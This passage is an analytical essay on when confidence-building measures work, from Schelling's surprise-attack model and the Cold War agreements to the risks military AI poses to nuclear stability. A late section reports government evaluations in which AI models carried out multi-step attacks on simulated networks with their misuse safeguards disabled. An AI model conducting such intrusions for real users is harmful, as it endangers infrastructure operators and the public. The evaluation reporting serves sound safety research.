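# When Confidence-Building Measures Work: Shared Fear of Surprise Attack, Verification, and Command and Control, from the Cold War to Military AI

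## What confidence-building measures are and what they are said to need

In September 1986 thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, agreed to warn one another before large military exercises in Europe. The host had to notify all the others in writing at least 42 days before any land exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. The notice had to give the purpose, the dates, the area and the size of the forces. The terms are in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), which diplomats negotiated for more than two and a half years under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum for talks between East and West.

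An army that leaves its barracks and masses its tanks for an exercise looks, from across the border, much like an army about to invade. A government that mistakes an invasion for an exercise leaves itself open to attack. If it mistakes an exercise for an invasion, it calls up its own forces, and its neighbours must then work out whether those forces are a threat. Early notice makes an exercise easier to recognise as harmless, and it makes a large movement without notice stand out as a reason for alarm. The rule had a gap, however, because if commanders sprang an exercise on their own troops, notice was due only when the troops set out.

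A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states take, alone or together, to lower the risk of unintended war, such as giving notice of exercises, sharing information or admitting observers. An unintended, or "inadvertent", war is one that no leader chose and that grows out of accident, error or misreading. European documents from 1986 onwards use the term "confidence- and security-building measure", or CSBM. Johan Jørgen Holst and Karen Alette Melander, two early writers on the subject, described the purpose as conveying "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher 1998), Cathleen Fisher's survey of the European record, quotes their phrase and shows how far usage has spread since. Some specialists keep the term for formal agreements on military openness, while others extend it to informal steps, including economic and cultural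 ones. The narrow meaning is more useful for asking whether CBMs work, because almost any friendly contact between governments would count under the broad one.

Arms control, unlike a CBM, is an agreement to give up or limit certain weapons or uses of them. A state that gave the required 42 days' notice of an exercise could still hold it at full size and keep all its tanks. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make the same distinction in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that people generally think of CBMs as less formal than arms control. Many are, and Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, counts unilateral and even tacit steps alongside negotiated ones. But the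 description fits the 1986 Stockholm document badly. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it the first arms control agreement since SALT II, the US–Soviet treaty of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons. It is therefore better to distinguish CBMs from arms control by what they restrict than by how formal they are.

The usual sorting of CBMs into four types goes back to Marie-France Desjardins, whose *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* also argues that advocates have oversold the idea. The types, with an example of each, are:

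- Information-sharing and communication: in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders.
- Inspection and observers: under the Stockholm terms, each state could send up to two observers to another state's larger exercises.
- "Rules of the road" for military operations: in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships.
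- Limits on readiness and operations: India and China have agreements, from 1996 and 2005, that discourage their troops from using firearms along the disputed border.

### Three conditions

Three conditions recur in explanations of why such measures succeed or fail: the rivals fear the same danger, each can check on the other without either giving up vital secrets, and leaders control the forces they make promises about.

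Rival governments have no reason to agree on confidence-building measures unless they share a fear of a war neither wants, which is different from fearing each other. A government that has decided to attack gains nothing by announcing its troop movements, and one that benefits from keeping its rival nervous gains little more. In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre give cyber operations as an example of a field without this shared fear. They write that the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in how states behave there, that some governments would like to avoid limits altogether, and that years of talks have produced few effective norms.

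A state has no reason to believe a notice of military activity that it cannot check, because a state preparing an invasion could easily send one describing an exercise. Checking requires inspection on site or monitoring from a distance. But an inspection thorough enough to settle the doubt may also show a future enemy where the defences are weak, so the Stockholm terms let hosts keep observers out of restricted sites.

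Some CBMs require verification and others only benefit from it, depending on how much a state risks by relying on the other side. A government that forgoes a weapon because it believes its rival has done the same is exposed if the rival cheats, while one that installs a hotline loses almost nothing if the other side never answers. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of human control over nuclear launch, which a government may want for its own reasons and can then commit to without first proving that others have done so.

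Control of forces matters because a government can make a promise sincerely and still have it broken by troops who never heard of it or who ignored it. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments' envoys had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Poor control also creates suspicion, since when a ship or patrol breaks an agreed rule, the other side often cannot tell whether the commander had orders to do so. An agreement can even add to this suspicion, because an accident that would once have been put down to clumsiness now looks like bad faith.

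### Where the conditions come from

It is unclear who proposed these three conditions as a set. The obvious place to look is *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) analysed the conditions that led to the early CBMs and concluded that such measures will probably fail today unless states adapt them. But they stress a different difficulty, that militaries have no combat experience with a new technology and so cannot be certain how it changes the implicit rules of warfare. They value dialogue between rivals chiefly because it might help militaries learn this faster.

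The three conditions also appear separately in other sources. The CNAS report mentions all of them in different places. It states that CBMs "rely on shared interests to succeed", that outsiders cannot see the programming of an autonomous system (a machine that, once launched, chooses some of its own actions), and that national leaders have imperfect command and control over their own forces. Fisher emphasizes two of the conditions. She thinks the risk that any clash in Europe might turn nuclear may have led both alliances to cooperate, and that civilian control over most national militaries "doubtless played a decisive role".

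Her list is much longer than three, however, and includes two blocs of roughly equal strength, a shared European culture and history, stable governments, standing institutions where diplomats met regularly, and large peace movements that pressed Western leaders to keep talking. She also counts obscurity as a help, since public attention was on the negotiations over nuclear missiles, which may have left the CBM negotiators freer to compromise. Ariel Levite and Emily Landau, whose study of the Middle East she draws on, start their own list, like the set of three, with a common interest in changing an uncomfortable situation. They add a willingness to meet, leaders strong enough to win support at home, and "favorable objective conditions" such as suitable geography and technology.

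Most of these lists describe Cold War Europe, a single case in which many conditions held at once, so they cannot show which ones mattered. Fisher asks which conditions were essential and which only helped, but leaves the question open. Evidence from other regions shows that at least one condition, settled borders, is not essential. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had tacitly accepted each other's borders before the first European CBMs, but India and Pakistan, and states in the Middle East, adopted modest CBMs while still rejecting each other's territorial claims. Shared fear, verification and control of forces also need to be tested as hypotheses against cases where one of them was absent.

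### What counts as success

Saying that CBMs "work" can mean any of four things: governments sign an agreement, they obey it, dangerous incidents become rarer, or a war is prevented. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and none guarantees the next. For example, the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft have continued to have incidents.

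Fisher notes that the factors that lead states to negotiate an agreement may differ from those that lead them to comply with it. Shared fear mostly explains why governments sign, while control over their forces mostly explains whether they can comply. Verification affects both, since a state may refuse to sign an agreement if it cannot check that others are complying, and may be tempted to violate one if others cannot check on it.

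Writers disagree most about whether the European measures prevented war. A book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004), credits them with "a real part" in easing tension and avoiding conflict between the blocs, and Krepon calls their role in improving East–West relations essential. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) is much less favorable. It argues that exercises remained a point of conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union despite the measures, and that there is little indication that the participants came to trust one another's intentions.

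The order of events also counts against the larger claims. The militarily significant measures came late, in 1986 and 1990, when relations between the superpowers were already changing. Fisher says the opening begun by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev paved the way for the 1990 agreement. Better relations may therefore have led to the stronger measures at least as much as they resulted from them. Fisher concludes that nobody has clearly established a causal link.

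Some of this disagreement arises because reducing risk and building trust are different goals. A notice can stop a government from mistaking an exercise for an invasion without persuading it that its neighbour is friendly. A failure to build trust is therefore weak evidence that CBMs failed to reduce risk, although it does suggest that the name "confidence-building" overstates what they do. Horowitz makes a suitably modest claim when he writes that the Incidents at Sea Agreement decreased the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Records of collisions and near misses can support or undermine this claim, but they cannot settle whether a war would have happened without the agreement.

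### What military AI covers

Military AI means machine-learning and autonomous systems that armed forces use. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples and applies them to new cases, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote.

Armies use AI for many purposes. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* compares the two countries' systems across five functions: generating targets, intercepting incoming fire, fire control, self-directed vehicles and swarms, and cyber and information operations. Armies also use AI in logistics, personnel, training and maintenance, which the comparison leaves out. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, adds planning systems that never move and notes that AI can be used at every stage of choosing and striking a target.

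This is why specialists call AI a general-purpose technology. Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the computer and the internal combustion engine rather than to missiles or aircraft. They consider it as unreasonable to expect militaries to do without AI altogether as to expect them to do without electricity.

A CBM for such a technology is harder to write. The Stockholm negotiators could put "300 battle tanks" into their text because all sides knew what a tank was and an observer could count them. AI has no such unit, since two drones of the same model may look identical but behave quite differently if their software differs. What counts as AI also changes; Horowitz observes that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably. Checks on arms agreements have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead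 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nothing comparable exists for detecting harmful behaviour in AI systems before it occurs.

The three conditions can also hold for one use of AI and fail for another. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that both governments saw a danger in letting a machine make it. But each would like the advantage of software that finds targets faster than the enemy can. A rival can observe a patrol drone's outward behaviour at sea, but it cannot observe an algorithm sorting radar signals inside an early-warning centre.

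## How fear of surprise attack gives rivals a common interest

In the 1950s, the danger that the United States and the Soviet Union most clearly shared was surprise attack, which depends on the victim having no time to prepare or respond. Both were building long-range missiles and already had bombers that could carry hydrogen bombs. Whichever struck first might destroy much of the other's nuclear force before it left the ground.

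Thomas Schelling, an American economist who had turned to nuclear strategy, worked out how this advantage could pull two governments into a war that neither wanted. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether rational rivals could end up attacking only because of what each expected the other to fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, and may shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot before the burglar does, and the burglar can see that too.

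Governments with nuclear weapons can be in the same position. If the side that strikes first does better in a war, a government that expects an attack has a reason to strike first, even though it would prefer peace. Its rival knows this and has to worry that the government will attack out of fear alone. That gives the rival its own reason to strike first, which makes the first government's fear more justified.

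### How much fear it takes

A small model shows when this reasoning leads to war. It is simpler than Schelling's, and its numbers are only illustrative. The table gives the value of each outcome to one government, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 1 (peace) | 0 |
| Government strikes | w = 0.8 | d = 0.3 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. But the government does not know what its rival will do, so let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting is then worth 1 − p on average, and striking is worth (1 − p)w + pd. Striking pays when

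p > (1 − w) / (1 − w + d).

With w = 0.8 and d = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.40. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30 percent should wait, because waiting is worth 0.70 and striking 0.65. At 50 percent it should strike, because waiting is worth 0.50 and striking 0.55.

The threshold depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. A government loses 1 − w if it attacks a rival that would have held back, and d if it waits for a rival that attacks. Schelling's general formula compares the same two losses. When a surprise attack brings a large gain, a government loses little by attacking mistakenly, so moderate fear is enough to make a peaceful government attack.

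Suppose both sides get better warning, so that an attacker is less likely to catch the other's bombers on the ground, and w falls to 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. The government that saw a 50 percent chance of attack should now wait, even though it trusts its rival no more than before. The rival can work this out too, so it has less reason to fear a panicked strike. A measure that removes the gain from surprise can therefore calm both sides at once. Strategists call the result crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely.

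### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that repeated rounds of "they think that we think" do not by themselves drive two calm calculators to attack. Suppose both know the basic chance that the other will attack through irrationality or accident. If that chance is high enough to make one side strike, the other anticipates it and both attack. If it is too low to move either side, neither has reason to fear anything beyond that basic chance. In his example, neither side chooses to attack when the chance is 20 percent on each side, but both do when it is 80 percent.

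Fear spirals when it raises the chance of attack without anyone deciding on war. Nerves can cause this, since a frightened householder is more likely to pull the trigger, and his trembling frightens the burglar. A fallible warning system can also cause it. Its operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with any given equipment they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will tell them to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. The government then becomes more dangerous to its rival, which has reason to adjust its own system in the same way.

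The chance of attack can rise steeply as each side reacts more strongly to the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side has a 5 percent basic chance of attacking and adds to it half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both chances settle at 10 percent. They settle at 25 percent if each side adds 80 percent of the other's chance, and at 50 percent if each adds 90 percent. A 50 percent chance is above the 0.40 threshold in the first example but below the 0.63 threshold that better warning produced.

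Confidence-building measures can therefore work in two ways. A message or notice that prevents a false alarm keeps p down, while a measure that makes surprise harder or less profitable raises the threshold. Schelling saw that both sides would gain if each demanded more evidence before reacting to an alarm, but that this is hard to agree on because neither can see the other's instructions. He suggested that they work on things both can see instead. The richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, much as a business partner might buy a padlock for a distrustful colleague who cannot afford one, so that neither can empty the vault alone. A state might also gain by giving up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack, if that ability makes its rival likely to attack.

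### A common interest without trust

President Eisenhower had already proposed a measure of this kind, which became known as Open Skies. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Schelling thought the proposal was new because of what governments would reveal under it. Military secrecy is usually an advantage, but a government that is not planning an attack wants its rival to see that for itself. Two governments afraid of an accidental war would both want the truth to come out, whereas a government planning an attack would disguise it.

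Moscow did not accept Open Skies. In November 1955 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that his government might consider aerial photography in the final stage of disarmament, which was a long way off. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of great-power attempts to cooperate on nuclear weapons, uses Open Skies as its example of a failed attempt.

Schelling took the argument further in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal *Daedalus* later reprinted (Schelling, 2005). He argued that the two superpowers shared an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, in avoiding false alarms, panic, loss of control and wars that a third party might provoke, and perhaps in saving money on weapons that cancelled each other out. This common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", he wrote, and pretending to trust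 each other might even obscure it. He gave the example of ancient despots who hated each other but exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

He made one exception, for a government that had already decided to attack. In the model, such a government has a w greater than 1, meaning that it prefers a successful surprise attack to peace. It would therefore rather attack than wait, however little it fears being attacked.

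Because the aim is to remove the reward for striking first, the weapons that most need protection are those a victim would use to retaliate. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. Larger forces can also be more stable than small ones. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker needs about 200 missiles to cut a force of 200 to 100, but about 2,400 to cut a force of 800 to 100. An agreement against surprise attack could therefore leave both sides with more weapons.

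Schelling also warned that such an agreement could go out of date quickly. A satellite that photographs missile bases is reassuring as long as it mainly gives warning of an attack. Once missiles are accurate enough to hit whatever the satellite finds, the same pictures help an attacker choose targets. He thought this might happen within a year, and that new evidence could overturn the case for a measure while diplomats were still negotiating it. Rivals may therefore share an interest in preventing surprise attack long after a particular measure has stopped serving it.

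### The Geneva conference of 1958

Governments soon had a chance to act on this interest. Experts from five NATO and five Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958. According to the Soviet account in *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack* (Sobolev 1959), their task was to recommend measures that governments could put into practice at once.

American officials already doubted that technical talks would get far. Before the talks, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that the technical side was too entangled with military and political questions to study alone, according to a State Department *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. In August the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), chaired by the chemist George Kistiakowsky, concluded that observation alone would give very poor protection against a massive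 attack, especially one by missiles. The group thought that limits on forces would have to accompany observation, and that the aim should be more to make surprise attack unrewarding than to lengthen the warning. It expected inspection to be more useful against accidental war. For example, if a nuclear weapon exploded and nobody knew why, a government with inspectors in place would be less likely to launch a massive counterattack. But the group also feared that an agreement would create a false sense of security.

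The American delegation nevertheless went to Geneva with instructions to discuss only technical and military matters. Its chief, William Foster, avoided disarmament in his opening speech and spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, not "preventing" it, as Soviet broadcasters pointed out in a transcript held by the CIA. The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss inspection and arms cuts together, and proposed an inspection zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe.

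Each side wanted to inspect what it feared most in the other. CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958) had predicted that Moscow would ask for observers at railway junctions, ports and motor highways, where an army would gather for an invasion, and would press for limits on American bombers. The Americans worried more about missiles, which the Soviet delegation refused to discuss. American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet interest in ground troops was sincere. Foster came away thinking that Soviet experts expected an attacker to mass its army first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, two retired generals who heard his report suspected that the Soviets were using ground troops as an excuse to keep inspectors away from missiles.

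Both sides also suspected, with some reason, that the other wanted inspection for spying. Before the conference, Minshull complained in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to base the American position only on the intelligence that inspectors could collect inside the Soviet Union. When the talks ended, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vassily Kuznetsov, accused the West of turning them "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", as N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky, who had been in Geneva, told Eisenhower that inspection would reveal to the Soviet Union where American forces were, how ready they were and how well protected. If inspection then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal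 from it.

The delegations never agreed on an agenda, and they adjourned without setting a date to meet again. Moscow proposed 5 January and then 15 January, but the conference did not resume. Foster said the American participants thought it would be useless to return on the same narrow terms.

The failure does not show that the fear was false. Foster reported that even many of the Defense Department officers on his staff had become interested in looking for an agreement. But "the same danger" can be too loose a description of the surprise attack that both delegations feared. One delegation talked mostly about armies and bombers and the other about missiles, and any plan that covered only one of these would have exposed one side more than the other.

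### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

Less than four years later, the Cuban missile crisis made the danger much harder to treat as a technical question. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two governments came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. On 27 October, the most dangerous day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and both countries sent up fighters. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, the kind of error Schelling had illustrated with his seagull. Meanwhile, important letters between the two leaders took hours to arrive.

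The hotline agreement followed in June 1963, and in August the two governments and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The timing suggests that the crisis helped, as does Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev on 28 October 1962, in which he had already asked that they give priority to a test ban.

Neither agreement was a new idea, however. Before the crisis, Schelling had argued for standby arrangements to communicate with potential enemies, and in April 1962 the United States had proposed rapid communications between heads of government as part of a disarmament plan. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958. General fear of nuclear war had been present all this time without producing either agreement. Both came only after two leaders went through a crisis in October 1962 that they might not have been able to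 stop, which suggests that a recent scare matters more than general fear.

But a scare does not always lead to an agreement. The superpowers' confrontation over West Berlin in 1961 did not produce a hotline, and that same year the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests, ending an informal moratorium that had lasted since 1958. Rivals can also reach agreements without a scare. European states first agreed to notify each other of military exercises at Helsinki in 1975, when relations between the blocs were fairly relaxed.

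The 1963 agreements were also much easier to make than the one the experts had failed to reach in Geneva. A hotline exposes no missile bases, and states could detect atmospheric tests from outside the testing country. The treaty left out underground tests, for which Washington had wanted inspections on Soviet soil. A State Department document shows that, after the 1958 conference, American officials cited its difficulties as a reason to think they had a better chance of monitoring nuclear tests than any other arms limit. So the Cuban crisis probably gave leaders a reason to finish agreements already within reach, but it did not get them to accept the kind of inspection they had rejected in 1958.

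*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling's ideas, gives fear of any kind less credit for the calmer relations of 1963 and attributes them to a political bargain. The United States undertook to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. This explanation is compatible with one based on fear, since a frightening crisis can make a political bargain more attractive, but the overlap makes it hard to tell how much the fear achieved by itself.

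More broadly, the essay argues that Schelling misread the history of how wars begin. Surprise attacks without a political quarrel behind them are extremely rare. Japan surprised the Americans at Pearl Harbor in 1941, but American leaders already knew that their demands made war with Japan very likely. The essay adds that most historians now attribute the First World War to deliberate political choices, not to mobilisation timetables that ran out of control.

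This is a good reason not to expect a hotline or an inspection scheme to settle a dispute, but a weaker reason to ignore the advantage of striking first. Schelling himself wrote, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In the model, a quarrel over Berlin or Cuba raises p, and it then matters whether the threshold is 0.40 or 0.63. Governments can also sign an agreement because they overestimate a danger, although the agreement will then prevent less than they hope.

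### Fear as a reason to arm and hide

The same fear can lead states away from agreement. Schelling observed that a government which thinks its rival is preparing a sudden attack will be tempted to build fast-reacting forces that can destroy the rival's weapons on the ground. These forces raise w for the government that builds them and give the rival more reason to worry.

Hiding forces has mixed effects. Foster told the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Soviet secrecy was "a very valuable military asset", because keeping the location of missile bases secret protected them as well as burying them under concrete would. The Americans had secrets to keep too. Hurricane winds had once grounded a very large part of their B-36 bomber force, and Schelling thought it far safer for a rival to know only that such things could happen than for its inspectors to watch one happen. Hidden forces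 can reduce a rival's temptation to attack, because it cannot destroy what it cannot find. But the rival also cannot see whether those forces are preparing to strike, so it may think an attack more likely even as its own temptation to attack falls. Submarines were less of a problem than most weapons, because they could hide and did not need to strike first to survive.

A government can also use a rival's fear to get what it wants. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling himself sent Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out. He recommended choosing targets more for their effect on Soviet leaders' sense of risk than for their military results. A state that follows this advice needs its rival to stay afraid, at least for a while, and will be reluctant to agree to measures that remove the danger. Paul Nitze, a senior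 American defence official, warned that if the United States used three weapons to make its point, the Soviet Union might reply with six and the United States with twelve, until one side decided it made sense to strike first with everything.

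## Whether military AI creates a threat that rivals fear together

American and Soviet leaders could both picture a surprise attack, even if they pictured different weapons. Military AI poses no single equivalent danger. Analysts discuss at least four: sensors and software that find hidden nuclear weapons, combat too fast for leaders to follow, AI-run cyberattacks on warning or command systems, and a sudden lead in general AI capability. Each could give a government a reason to strike first, but a confidence-building measure also requires both governments to want to remove the same danger.

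### Hidden launchers and submarines

States protect their second-strike capability largely by hiding it. They move some missiles around on trucks, called mobile launchers, and send others to sea in submarines. Horowitz describes how AI might expose both. On land, drones would watch large areas for long periods, and algorithms would combine their pictures with other intelligence fast enough to follow launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors on the routes that submarines must take, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, would detect them as they passed, and software would calculate where to search next. A state that expected to lose its hidden weapons this way would feel pressure in a crisis to fire them first.

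Horowitz doubts that AI alone can do this. An attacker would have to track all the mobile launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its forces and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Underwater drones are small, have limited power and communicate poorly through water. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors with better batteries, smaller electronics and better software.

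A simple calculation with invented numbers supports his caution. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and its rival has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is still about 64 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, it is about 18 percent. The calculation treats each attack as independent, which probably overstates the chance that any survive, because a tracking program that can identify one disguised launcher is likely to identify the others.

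One reply to these doubts, which Horowitz himself concedes, is that the danger grows if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all advance faster than most experts assume. Another is that hunting mobile weapons with AI is no longer hypothetical. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Iranian crews then tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones found them. But the hunt went on for months, and each side had to check whether it had hit its target and sometimes try again. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state could not count on a chance to try again.

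The fear is also unequal. According to AI Frontiers, China has about 600 warheads and the United States has 3,700. Fewer Chinese weapons would likely survive an attack, so Chinese planners have more reason to worry about tracking than American planners, who may see it as an advantage.

### Secure and vulnerable states

Horowitz builds his main argument on this difference in vulnerability. He concludes that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. AI offers nuclear forces speed and endurance but makes them somewhat less reliable. A government that is confident enough of its weapons would survive an attack gains little from the extra speed, so it has little reason to risk a malfunction. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war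 might accept that risk and, for example, automate its early warning or build a system that launches by itself if the leadership is dead.

His examples fit, although there are few. The United States, which has good reason for confidence, promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. While its B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces wanted it to have a crew. Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 President Putin described an underwater drone, now named Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear warhead, though analysts dispute how close it is to deployment. Horowitz suspects that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would also find automation tempting, but he calls this an empirical question.

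China is a harder case because it has said that it will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, even though its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for making nuclear decisions. Published requests would not reveal a secret programme, but they suggest that vulnerability is not the only influence on whether a state uses AI for such decisions.

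Another is how much a leader trusts machines compared with officers. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch, and AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else. But Horowitz thinks an autocrat who fears that his officers might disobey could welcome a system that puts fewer people between him and the weapons.

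AI can also make a vulnerable state safer. Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines or aircraft able to stay deployed for months might make a small nuclear force harder to destroy. He expects the greatest danger early on, when users overrate a new system. Later they may trust it too little and decline to use software that could have exposed a false alarm.

If Horowitz is right, a secure state has a selfish reason to care whether its rival feels secure. Suppose American tracking of another government's weapons persuaded it to automate its launch system. A software error could then kill Americans, so the United States might be safer if it left some of those weapons hidden. Schelling's padlock for a distrustful partner follows the same logic. But Horowitz also expects vulnerable states to be less willing to promise human control over launch, because they gain the most from an automatic trigger.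 An agreement may therefore be hardest to reach with the governments whose restraint matters most.

### Combat at machine speed

Armed forces want AI partly to act before an opponent has time to decide. Horowitz explains that this speed could spread pressure from a conventional war to nuclear forces. A government that thinks it could be defeated within hours may adopt "launch on warning", firing when sensors report an attack but before anything has landed. Or it may authorize commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both policies make a false alarm more dangerous, and a rival that knows about them has more reason to strike early.

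AI Frontiers warns that leaders could have less time to confirm a nuclear attack and choose a response. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes, but boost-glide missiles, which Russia, China and the United States are all developing or fielding, could cut this to less than ten. These missiles fly little faster than older long-range missiles, but AI-assisted navigation helps them manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and then had time to discard them.

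Horowitz gives several reasons to expect less trouble. Software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders back some of the lost minutes. Nuclear states already plan for a conventional war that goes badly, so a fast defeat might not change their nuclear policy. He is less reassuring about countries that run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems, because an attack on one could disable the other.

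Of military AI's risks, speed is the most like the danger of the 1950s, since a false alarm that leaves only minutes to decide threatens everyone. But each side creates this danger by seeking speed for itself, and neither gains by slowing down alone. The Chinese military wants AI to help it attack the enemy's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and the American military has spent heavily on shortening its own.

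There is little evidence so far that machine speed leads to nuclear escalation. One military analysis called the fighting with Iran a "90-second war" because it was so fast, and AI Frontiers found nothing connecting AI to the decision to start it. But that war was not between two major nuclear powers, so it is a weak test of that risk.

### Cyberattacks that AI runs

A cyberattack could start a war by accident if it hit the systems leaders rely on to know what is happening. False data might make a nonexistent attack appear on an early-warning centre's screens. Blank screens might be almost as bad, because a government in a crisis would have to guess whether a rival had disabled them in preparation for a strike. States could attempt such cyberattacks before modern AI, but they needed scarce experts, and AI makes much of that expertise easier to obtain.

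The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models beat it on first use, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

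| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that his staff had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The institute also judged that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

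The test made the attacker's job easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company network is also a poor stand-in for a missile-warning system, which its operators may keep off the internet. The results make attacks on ordinary infrastructure, including the civilian networks that armed forces rely on, more plausible, but they are only indirect evidence about nuclear command.

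Attacks outside the laboratory are less sophisticated. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency's head still expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

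### A shared scare or a reason to race

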